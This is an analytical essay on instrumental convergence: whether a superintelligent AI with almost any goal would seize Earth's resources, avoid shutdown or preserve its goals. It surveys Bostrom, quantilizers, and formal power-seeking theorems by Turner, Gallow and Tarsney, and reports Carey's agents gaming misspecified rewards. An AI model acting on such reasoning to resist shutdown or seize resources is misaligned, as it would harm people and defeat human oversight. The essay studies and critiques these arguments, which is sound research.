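- resource acquisition

Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent with reliable expert advice, which may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it settles on a rock, when it has less need for it.

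Bostrom argues that the last item can apply even to an AI without rivals. One reason to doubt this is that people pile up wealth partly to impress each other, and an AI with nobody to impress might want only enough computers to run its own mind. But the value of resources depends on the available technology. Someone with hand tools can't do much with an extra mountain, while an AI with mature technology could turn it into computers that let it think faster or for longer, or into backup systems and defenses. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily consume more than one planet. Mature technology would also make resources easier to get. To start settling a large part of the observable universe, the AI would need to build and launch only one successful von Neumann probe, a spaceship that makes copies of itself from the material it finds.

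The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that such scenarios "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. Pinker adds that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is close to his own orthogonality thesis. But the chess robot robs the bank to win at chess, not to dominate anybody, so it has no reason to stop just because it lacks an alpha-male psychology.

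*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, raises the more technical objection that a program's goal has meaning only within the space of options it searches. This is correct about Stockfish, which searches only legal chess moves and so will never consider robbing a bank, however good at chess it becomes. Omohundro's conclusion therefore applies only to systems that make plans about the real world, but a superintelligence would be such a system.

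### Paperclips, a theorem and a painting

Comparing three goals with little in common makes it easier to judge the claim about "almost any" goal. *Paperclip maximizer*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines an AI whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. A small paperclip weighs about a gram, so every extra gram of steel adds to the total. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four more paperclips. Energy runs the mines and mills, and later the machinery that keeps finished paperclips from rusting. Computing helps the AI do all this with less waste. The AI can always use more steel, because twice as many paperclips are always worth twice as much.

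An AI trying to prove a theorem would benefit from more computers and the energy to run them. Suppose a year of searching with its present computers gives it a 1 percent chance of finding a proof, and each additional set of computers has an independent 1 percent chance. With a thousand sets, its chance of success within the year is about 99.996 percent.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, used this kind of goal in a thought experiment. An AI sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and takes over all of Earth's resources to build the supercomputers it needs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The problem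 evidently didn't need a planet's worth of computers, and Claude helped solve it without trying to seize them. This is little evidence about an AI that cared only about the theorem and could take whatever it liked, since neither was true of Claude.

Even protecting one painting, which looks like the most modest of these goals, could take more and more resources. Suppose fire, theft or war has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the painting each year. Its chance of surviving the next 10,000 years is then about 37 percent. If a deeper vault, spare power supplies and a watch for asteroids reduce the annual risk to one in a million, the chance rises to 99 percent. The AI could keep adding protection, because the vault has to withstand ice ages, volcanoes and eventually the Sun, which will make the Earth too hot for oceans in roughly a billion years. It would use matter for the walls, energy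 for climate control and computing to predict threats. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that cares only about one small volume of space could harvest the rest of the cosmos to defend that space and calculate better ways of using it.

There are exceptions, such as an AI whose final goal is to use as little energy as possible. Premise 3 allows for them, since it covers only "almost any" goal. But the premise is also weak, because it implies only that the painting's guard would gain something from a second planet, and the gain might be tiny.

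### Whether an AI would go that far

Thorstad breaks instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. Applied to resources, Goal Realization is the claim that having more resources would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably try to get more. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would try to get so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The byproduct argument needs a still stronger claim, because humanity could lose control of its future and survive.

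Thorstad's own example shows that these claims are very different. He tries to get money, since he very much hopes to receive his monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank for it, and most people have even less interest in ruling the world. Goal Pursuit can also fail when Goal Realization holds. A monk who has sworn never to own anything won't try to get rich, although money would help him feed the poor. In his definition, Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the single word "implying", but the examples of the paperclips, the theorem and the painting support only Goal Realization.

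Premise 2 removes one reason for restraint, since a strictly indifferent AI has no scruples about people. It might still hold back because taking resources requires time and effort and can go wrong. Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways of getting resources may often find it not worth the effort, and that the same may be true of agents with equally powerful rivals. Premise 1 rules out such rivals, so an unopposed AI's choice depends on whether Earth's resources are worth more to it than the small effort and risk that remain.

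### Whether an AI has to be consistent

This comparison of gains and losses assumes that the AI weighs them consistently. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) supports this assumption with the example of a traveler who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. She will travel in circles and never be better off by her own standards. Anyone who noticed could make money by selling her the next ticket. Omohundro expects an AI that can modify itself to look for such weaknesses and remove them whenever that doesn't take too many resources. He says that, in the limit, it would behave as an expected utility maximizer.

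People support this conclusion by citing theorems that supposedly show an agent is liable to choose badly by its own standards unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist.

Thorstad does not pursue the question, but he cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who doubts that avoiding exploitation would turn advanced AI into an expected utility maximizer. An agent gains little from being immune to swindles that nobody attempts, and a fraudster can still cheat a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it. Finding the best option in every possible situation also takes an enormous amount of computing. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet boards still vote and their companies survive. Bostrom grants that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses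 little by having some incoherent beliefs.

A deeper problem is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades are rational if what she most wants is a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, even though she ends up with an apple again and is three pennies poorer. Even a rock maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest value to lying still. A proof that superintelligences must maximize expected utility would therefore not show that they want resources. The argument works only if the AI cares how the world turns out over a long period, which does not follow from consistency.

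These doubts weaken Omohundro's argument more than they weaken the assumption itself. Developers want AI systems that can finish long tasks, and a system that keeps undoing its own work is bad at them, so training probably pushes AI toward pursuing goals more steadily. But an AI could pursue goals steadily enough to run a company for years without pursuing any of them to the point of using up a planet's resources.

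### Goals with an end

A goal is open-ended if more resources can always advance it a little further. The paperclip maximizer has such a goal, and premise 4 is true if Earth's matter is worth more to it than the resources it would use up getting that matter. Making exactly one million paperclips is a satiable goal, since about a tonne of steel is enough.

Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips might never stop either. (His 2014 book uses this number, and his 2012 paper makes the same argument with 32.) However often the AI counts the paperclips, it can't rule out a mistake or a false memory. If exactly one million paperclips have a utility of 1 and any other number has a utility of 0, an AI that is 99.9999 percent sure it has succeeded has an expected utility of 0.999999. In this example, each further round of checks and repairs raises that figure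 by removing nine tenths of the remaining doubt, but needs ten times as many data centers as the round before.

| Round | Data centers needed | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000009 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00000009 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000000009 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000000009 |

The gain never reaches zero, so an AI with nothing better to do carries on. Round 10 takes a billion data centers.

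A very small penalty for using resources changes the result. Suppose that each data center the AI uses lowers its utility by one hundred-millionth. Round 1 is still worthwhile, but round 2 would lower utility by 0.0000001 and raise it by only 0.00000009, so the AI stops after using one data center. If the penalty is 10,000 times smaller, the AI goes through two more rounds and stops after using 111. A doubt that only one gigantic project could settle would be more dangerous. If the AI thought there was a 0.1 percent chance that its senses were deceiving it, for example, the smaller penalty would justify a project of up to a billion data centers.

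An AI might avoid large projects because developers built in a dislike of effort, or because an accident could destroy the paperclips. Weighing the paperclips again is a much safer check. An AI that tried the safest checks first might never reach the point where converting a planet was the best check left. Developers could also subtract points for everything the AI changes, compared with a world where it was never switched on. They would have to cap the goal's value too, or enough paperclips would make up for any penalty.

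Asking only for a 99 percent probability of a million paperclips may not solve the problem. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the AI would never be fully certain it had reached 99 percent, and could keep checking whether it had. This objection seems wrong if the AI can simply read off how confident it is. But an AI with a goal about its own confidence could achieve it by becoming overconfident, without making any paperclips.

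### Deadlines, places and impatience

A short deadline is a better safeguard than a fixed number. If an AI wants a million paperclips to exist at midnight tonight and cares about nothing afterwards, it has no reason to check them tomorrow. Until midnight it still has a reason to gather whatever improves its chances, so how much the deadline protects us depends on how much a superintelligence can do in a day. A deadline ten years away might not protect us at all. If the AI has to make a million paperclips every year, protecting future production gives it a reason to avoid reckless projects, but also a reason to secure its steel supply permanently.

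A goal limited to one place can still call for resources far beyond it. An AI guarding a painting in a single room, for example, could use an asteroid defense system to protect it. Limiting where the goal applies doesn't limit where the AI acts, so developers would have to restrict that separately.

Impatience makes long investments less attractive. If an AI valued a paperclip tomorrow half as much as a paperclip today, a factory that took 30 days to build would have to make about a billion paperclips for every one the AI gave up today to build it. The AI would skip the factory and make paperclips from nearby wire. Bostrom argues in a footnote that discounting the future at a steady rate would never make an expanding AI stop, because the AI discounts the resources needed to launch a later probe as well as those the probe will gather. He adds that this holds up to a constant factor, but that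 factor can be decisive because the AI uses resources at launch and gains them only after the probe arrives. If the journey takes four years, an AI this impatient would count the gains as worth practically nothing, whenever it launched the probe. Bostrom's conclusion therefore applies only to far more patient agents. Impatience is only partly reassuring, however, because the nearest resources are on Earth.

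With diminishing returns, each extra unit of resources helps less than the one before. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of units it controls. With 1,000 units its utility is 0.999, and the rest of the universe could add at most 0.001. Suppose also that if it tried to take the rest and failed, it would be left with one unit and a utility of 0. It would not try if the chance of failure were more than 0.1 percent. *Superintelligence 12* lists risk-averse preferences like these among the factors that might make an AI less ambitious, along with short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill.

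But the AI refuses only because of the risk. If nobody can oppose it (premise 1), the bid may be almost safe, and then even a gain of 0.001 is worth having. Bostrom also expects acquiring resources to keep getting easier, so expansion might continue even as returns decline steeply. An AI that took few resources while it had rivals could therefore take far more once they were gone.

A real AI would probably have many goals at once. If 999 of them are satiable and one is open-ended, the AI would meet the 999 and then spend its spare resources on the last one. That helps the case for premise 4, because a single open-ended goal can be enough. But a satiable goal, such as keeping the Amazon rainforest as it is, can also protect the planet. Defenders therefore also need to assume that none of the AI's other goals limits how it pursues the open-ended one.

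Critics of Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through the universe appeal to his own orthogonality thesis. If an AI can have almost any goal, it might value untouched nature, prefer to keep its activities within the solar system, or want to economize on resources. Bostrom's argument about defending a small region is a good reply if the AI merely cares about one place, but not if it objects to expansion. It is unclear how common such objections would be. Developers might well choose goals of this kind, but premise 2 already supposes that the AI's goals are not what its developers intended. In any case, an AI with no interest in other stars might have more use for Earth, where people live, than one that settled the galaxy and could get nearly everything it wanted elsewhere.

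### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people seldom look for the best possible option. They satisfice, meaning they take one that is good enough. An AI that satisfices with a threshold of 0.99 accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.99, so it can stop once it has made and counted its million paperclips.

But the AI doesn't have to. Turning the Earth into a paperclip-checking machine also has an expected utility above 0.99, so that plan is just as acceptable. What the AI does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition doesn't specify. Another acceptable plan is to build an expected utility maximizer to do the work, a danger that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) discusses.

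The post introduces the quantilizer, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, for picking a plan more safely. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which might be all the actions a person could take, each with the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up 10 percent of the probability, and picks at random from those. Developers can set this fraction, *q*, to a value other than 10 percent. The key property, as Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, is that the probability of a quantilizer taking any given action is at most 1/*q* times that action's probability in the base distribution.

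Suppose one human paperclip maker in a million would seize the world's steel supply. A quantilizer with a fraction of 10 percent would seize it with a probability of at most one in 100,000, even if that plan had the highest expected utility, in which case a maximizer would seize it for certain. By the same reasoning, the expected harm from this quantilizer is at most ten times that from the person it is based on. With a fraction of 1 percent, it is at most a hundred times.

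One in 100,000 is a small risk for a single decision, but if the AI makes 100,000 independent decisions at that level of risk, the chance of at least one seizure is about 63 percent. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games. The risk also depends heavily on the base distribution. A quantilizer will rarely hand its work over to a maximizer if people in its position rarely do so, but it is fairly normal for AI developers to build a more capable AI to do the job. Quantilizing also limits ability, since a quantilizer with a fraction of 1 percent performs roughly as well as the best of a hundred human attempts. Anyone who wants superhuman results has a reason to choose a smaller fraction, which weakens the protection.

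Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, rewarding the agents for something slightly different from what he wanted. In one task he wanted a robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, another agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, and they did better than the ordinary agents at what Carey actually wanted on all three tasks. They were clearly better than simple imitation of the humans only at hopping, and only when they learned from the top 1 percent of the recordings. They were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, although Carey reports in his abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

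One of those two tasks was pinball, the only task for which the theory guaranteed the quantilizers a minimum performance. The guarantee requires an upper limit on how good the effects missing from the stated reward can be. In pinball the only such effect was a penalty for trapping the ball, so the limit was zero. Carey proves that if these effects can be good or bad without limit, imitation still has a guaranteed minimum performance but quantilization does not. An AI that can rearrange a planet seems closer to the unlimited case than to pinball, because its plans could have enormous side effects, good or bad.

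## What has been proved about power and resources

Examples such as the paperclips and the painting cannot cover every goal an AI might have, so several researchers have tried to prove general results about agents with unknown goals. Most of these results build on the fact that free options never make an agent worse off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that extra options cannot lower the expected value of an agent's best plan if the agent can still do everything it could before without giving anything up. Someone with a bus ticket who finds a train ticket can still take the bus, but looking for a train ticket takes time, and she might miss the bus. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to some goals in some environments and leaves open whether an AI produced by training would use its extra options well.

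### A universe in two regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. At each step, the AI chooses an action in every region and decides which of its resources to use there. Some actions use up resources, others produce them, and resources from one region can be used in another. The AI's utility is the sum of a separate score for each region's final state, and the AI always follows the plan with the highest utility. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

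Suppose an AI has 20 units of energy and there are two regions, a factory and a place where humans live. Each unit the AI uses in the factory makes one paperclip. Stripping the human region takes 2 units of energy and yields 10. If the AI leaves the region alone, it makes 20 paperclips. If it strips the region, it makes 20 − 2 + 10 = 28, so an indifferent AI strips it.

Now suppose the AI adds a bonus if the human region stays habitable. As with the bonus *w* earlier, the AI spares the region only if the bonus is larger than the 8 paperclips it gives up. With a bonus of 3, leaving the region alone is worth 23, which is less than the 28 the AI gets from using it. A bonus of 10 raises the value of leaving it alone to 30, so the AI spares the region.

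Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. Suppose that extracting resources from a region yields at least as many as it uses, and that these resources would let an AI do better elsewhere than it could without them. If the AI is indifferent to the region, every optimal plan then involves taking something from it. The same holds for an AI that does care about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's condition could make to its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs are not difficult, and that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

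The model is still useful for identifying what a critic has to deny. In the example, giving the AI a thousand extra units from elsewhere doesn't change the result, since stripping the human region would still make 8 more paperclips. So the far greater supply of matter and energy in space is not enough reason to expect a superintelligence to ignore Earth, as some people do. The critic needs to show that the AI would lose more than it gained by stripping Earth, or that it would have no use for the extra resources.

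An AI that wants only 20 paperclips gets them whether or not it strips the human region, so both plans are optimal and nothing in the model determines which one it follows. The theorem about every optimal plan does not apply to this AI, because the theorem assumes that the AI's demand for resources has not run out. That assumption is most of premise 4, so the theorem cannot prove that premise.

The theorem also does not imply that anyone dies. It implies that an optimal plan takes something from the human region, which could be as little as the space for one solar panel in an empty desert. The region would become uninhabitable only if the AI kept gaining from each additional unit of resources it took until people could no longer live there.

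Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which an AI uses up the resources of a region it doesn't care about. Each region is a row of cells containing a 0, a 1 or an X, and the AI wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which leaves a permanent X, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the human region starts as 0101 and the other region as 0000, an AI that cares only about the other region burns all four human cells and uses the energy to fill the other region with 1s. The human region ends up as XXXX and the other as 1111.

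If the AI values 1s equally in both regions, it burns three of the six 0s and uses the energy to turn the other three into 1s. This also destroys the alternating pattern that the humans presumably liked. An AI can therefore care about a region without caring about what its inhabitants want. But the result depends on the AI's goal assigning no value to the pattern, since an AI that valued 0101 would have left the human region as it was.

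The agent in this model always finds the best plan, exists outside the universe it acts on, and can predict the effects of its actions even where other agents live. These are large idealizations, but they fit an argument about an unopposed superintelligence better than they fit most arguments about AI. The model also assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans, and provides no evidence about how likely such an AI is.

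### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work out what would be best for most of the goals an AI could have, without assuming any particular goal. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards, with a rate close to 1 making it very patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total discounted reward.

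They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they take a probability distribution over reward functions, calculate how well an optimal agent starting from *s* would do under each one, and average the results:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total over endless steps into an average per step.

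Suppose an AI can either switch itself off, which leaves it in one final state forever, or stay on and settle in any of *k* other final states. Suppose also that the reward for each final state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the *k* + 1 states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 50 percent if *k* is 1, 90 percent if *k* is 9 and 99.9 percent if *k* is 999.

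The power measure is also higher when the agent can choose between more final states. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two final states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The theorems hold even if the rewards are not independent. Turner and colleagues define what holds for "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, listing every way to shuffle its rewards among the states, and counting how many make each choice optimal. Suppose the final states are off, a library and a garden, and the rewards 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to them in six ways. The off state gets the 5 in two of these, and the library or the garden gets it in the other four, so staying on is optimal in most cases.

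"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that the option with more possibilities is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative, provided that what the agent can do after choosing it includes a relabeled copy of what it could do otherwise, and that the two sets of states are suitably separate. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game. For an agent that maximizes its average reward, most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghosts, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

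These proofs cover only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. A trained agent need not be even approximately optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the work to many other ways of making decisions. Many of these are "retargetable," meaning roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices, and this leads to similar tendencies.

How much the agent values later rewards also matters. Suppose staying on leads first into a corridor with its own reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to later rewards, so it compares only the corridor with the off state. Each is equally likely to be better, however many rooms lie beyond the corridor.

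The main limitation for the argument about resources is that the theorems concern keeping options open, which falls well short of showing that an AI would strip the planet. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", and they say they do not yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

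### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar assumptions but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with random desires. Each possible world, meaning a complete way things could turn out, gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. Gallow assumes that these numbers are independent of one another, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. He proves that in any one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

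Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is biased toward options that leave less to chance. An option that is certain to lead to one world has an expected utility equal to a single random number. An option that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has an expected utility equal to the average of four random numbers, which varies only half as much. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

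Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and that changing her desires now would make her take the first. Keeping her desires leaves her two worlds to choose from, while changing them leaves only one. If the three worlds' values are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that keeping her desires is better. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the broader idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

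Finally, Gallow finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. In one example, someone offers Sia a different prize each day, and she can either take it and end the game or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, waiting on the first day is best unless the first prize is her favorite, so she waits with 90 percent probability. This is the same calculation as for the off switch with *k* = 9.

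Bostrom described an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Gallow thinks the three biases he identified support this conclusion weakly at best. A bias makes an option more likely than some alternatives, but not necessarily likely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to pick either.

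It is also unclear whether the biases favor killing people. A plan to wipe out humanity depends on how people respond, which could leave a great deal to chance, and a world without people might give Sia fewer decisions to make. The biases do not always favor Sia's survival either. Suppose she can either stop safely, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so the bias toward later choices favors playing.

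In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, a page of exchanges on the forum LessWrong, Jeremy Gillen objects that none of Gallow's models contains an action that resembles gaining resources or improving technology. Gillen compares a plan of a million small changes to the world with a plan that first improves the AI's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. He accepts that random desires are equally likely to favor either plan. But he argues that nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what he takes instrumental convergence to mean.

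Gaining resources can be necessary for most possible goals even when no single plan is more likely to succeed than another. Suppose a robot at position 0 on a road wants to end up at a whole number from −10 to 10, and each number is equally likely to be its goal. The robot has three moves. It can walk up to one step in each, or use the first to build a car and then drive up to five steps in each of the other two. It can reach only 7 of the 21 positions by walking, but all of them by driving. Building the car is therefore necessary for 14 of the possible goals and does no harm for the other 7. Yet any two plans that end in different places are equally likely to reach the robot's goal.

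Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other in a case like Gillen's. More plans may begin with better technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

Their disagreement seems to depend on what the random desires are about. The robot cares only about where it ends up, while Sia's desires can also cover everything that happens on the way, so arriving at 2 by car and arriving at 2 on foot are separate worlds with unrelated values. To an agent like Sia, a car is useful only if it makes more plans available. Such desires are possible, but people build AI systems to get results, and an agent that wants a result will usually value two routes to it almost equally. Gillen's objection therefore seems right about the agents that matter here.

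An AI in a hurry may still have no reason to gather resources, as with the paperclip factory. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible.

### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the idea that agents converge on pursuing power. He too considers an expected utility maximizer with a random utility function, but he assumes less about how that function is chosen. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is, every range of possible utility functions must have a nonzero probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

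Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a random agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

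Power is harder to define. In Tarsney's framework, a position is a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every possible outcome. Suppose the world will end up full of paperclips, staples or pins. Every lottery is then a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty of one outcome, and every position is a region of the triangle. The position of an agent with no influence is a single point, such as a one-third chance of each outcome. Tarsney examines four ways one position can be more powerful than another.

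| Power relation | What the more powerful region contains | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The whole of the other region, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The whole of the other region, away from its own edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the other region with the outcomes relabeled, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabeled copy of the other region, away from its own edges | Strict |

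Suppose the agent with a one-third chance of each outcome could gain the ability to raise the probability of any one outcome it chose to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the other two. This ability is interiority, and any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would want it. An agent that values only staples would raise its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2, so it would accept at least a small risk to gain the ability.

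Suppose instead that the agent could only gain the ability to shift some probability from staples to paperclips, which is a case of inclusion. An agent that prefers paperclips wants this ability, while one that prefers staples has no use for it but loses nothing by having it. If agents that see no difference choose at random, about three quarters of all agents choose the more powerful position.

Relabeling the outcomes allows comparisons between positions that offer different things, but weakens the prediction. Suppose one position gives the agent a fixed lottery with a 1/2 chance of paperclips and a 1/3 chance of staples. Another lets it choose between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of paperclips and a 1/2 chance of staples, and a lottery with a 1/6 chance of paperclips and a 2/3 chance of staples. All three lotteries have a 1/6 chance of pins. The position with a choice is more powerful by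 permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers paperclips to staples takes the position with the fixed lottery, and every agent that prefers staples takes the one with a choice, so a random agent is equally likely to take either position.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but so are birthday candles that you can have without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary. He also accepts that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy such demanding definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to interiority, since they can make an agent better at whatever it tries to do, although he says this "involves quite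 a bit of idealization".

A complete ranking of positions by power would allow predictions in every case. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can work, even in the weak sense, without more information about the agent's goals. His proof compares two abilities, illustrated here with three outcomes. A veto removes one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. A boost gives one outcome a probability of 3/5 and each of the others 1/5. The following table shows the expected utility of each ability for two kinds of agent.

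| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please (values one outcome at 1 and two at 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Agents that are easy to please choose the veto, while agents that are hard to please choose the boost. Under Tarsney's assumptions, nearly all random agents could be easy to please, or nearly all could be hard to please. Any ranking of the two positions, even one that rates them equal, therefore makes the wrong prediction for some population of random agents. The painting's guard is easy to please because any future in which the painting survives satisfies it. A paperclip maximizer is hard to please because very few futures contain close to the maximum number of paperclips. Both would want power, but they could disagree about which of two positions was better.

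This problem does not arise for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The region for absolute power is the whole triangle, which contains the region for every other position, so no agent can do better in any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

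Agents might therefore take large risks to get absolute power. Suppose an agent that does nothing gets one of the three outcomes at random, while an agent that tries for absolute power and fails gets the outcome it likes least. The hard-to-please agent has an expected utility of 1/3 if it does nothing, so it tries if its chance of success is above 1/3. The easy-to-please agent has an expected utility of 2/3 if it does nothing, so it tries only if its chance is above 2/3.

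Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting what AI systems do in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people are far from having all of it. The case for premise 3 as a prediction of behavior is therefore strongest if premise 1 is true, so the two premises depend on each other more than listing them separately suggests.

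An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power limits another's when they want different things and neither will give way. People presumably would not give way if an AI wanted their farmland.

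### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, one of which he calls premise shifting. Critics doubt that an AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but the theorems show only that an AI would tend to avoid being switched off. That helps to answer people who think we could simply turn off a dangerous AI. It does not show that an AI would be dangerous, because one that wanted to save the whales would also achieve more by staying on.

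This objection is correct, and Turner and colleagues could hardly dispute it, since they present their claim about resources as a conjecture. It does not apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which is about taking resources. Thorstad criticizes their work only in a longer version of his paper.

One of his objections replaces the off state with Dreamland. An AI that goes there can never leave, but it can move freely among a huge number of states, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 991 final states and the rest of the world has 9, the calculation for the off switch implies that a random agent has a 99.1 percent chance of choosing Dreamland. If that reasoning were sound, developers could make AI safe just by teaching it about Dreamland.

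Anyone who finds this absurd will probably reply that an AI would value all sheep-counting states about equally. If so, the number of states isn't what matters, and we can't expect an AI to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

Dreamland is a serious problem for arguments that count states, because the number of states depends on how finely the modeler divides up the world, but it is much less of a problem for arguments from inclusion. Tarsney points out that, with a little idealization, an AI that stays on can get whatever would have happened after its shutdown by doing nothing. Similarly, an AI outside Dreamland could count sheep whenever it liked, so staying out would give it all of Dreamland's options and more, however many states the modeler assigned to the sheep. The inclusion argument supports a weaker prediction than *k*/(*k* + 1), because an AI that wanted only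 to count sheep would lose nothing by going in. The argument also leaves out any danger in staying out, such as people trying to destroy the AI.

Thorstad's other objection is that shuffling an agent's values has no bearing on what the agent does. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he acts on the values he has, and it is implausible that he could easily have had the reverse. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers give helping her the highest value, so most favor a crime, but this doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

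Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be likelier than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good one. In his thesis, however, Turner (2022) went further and concluded that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". This would follow only if the process that produced the agent was about equally likely to give it any of the possible goals.

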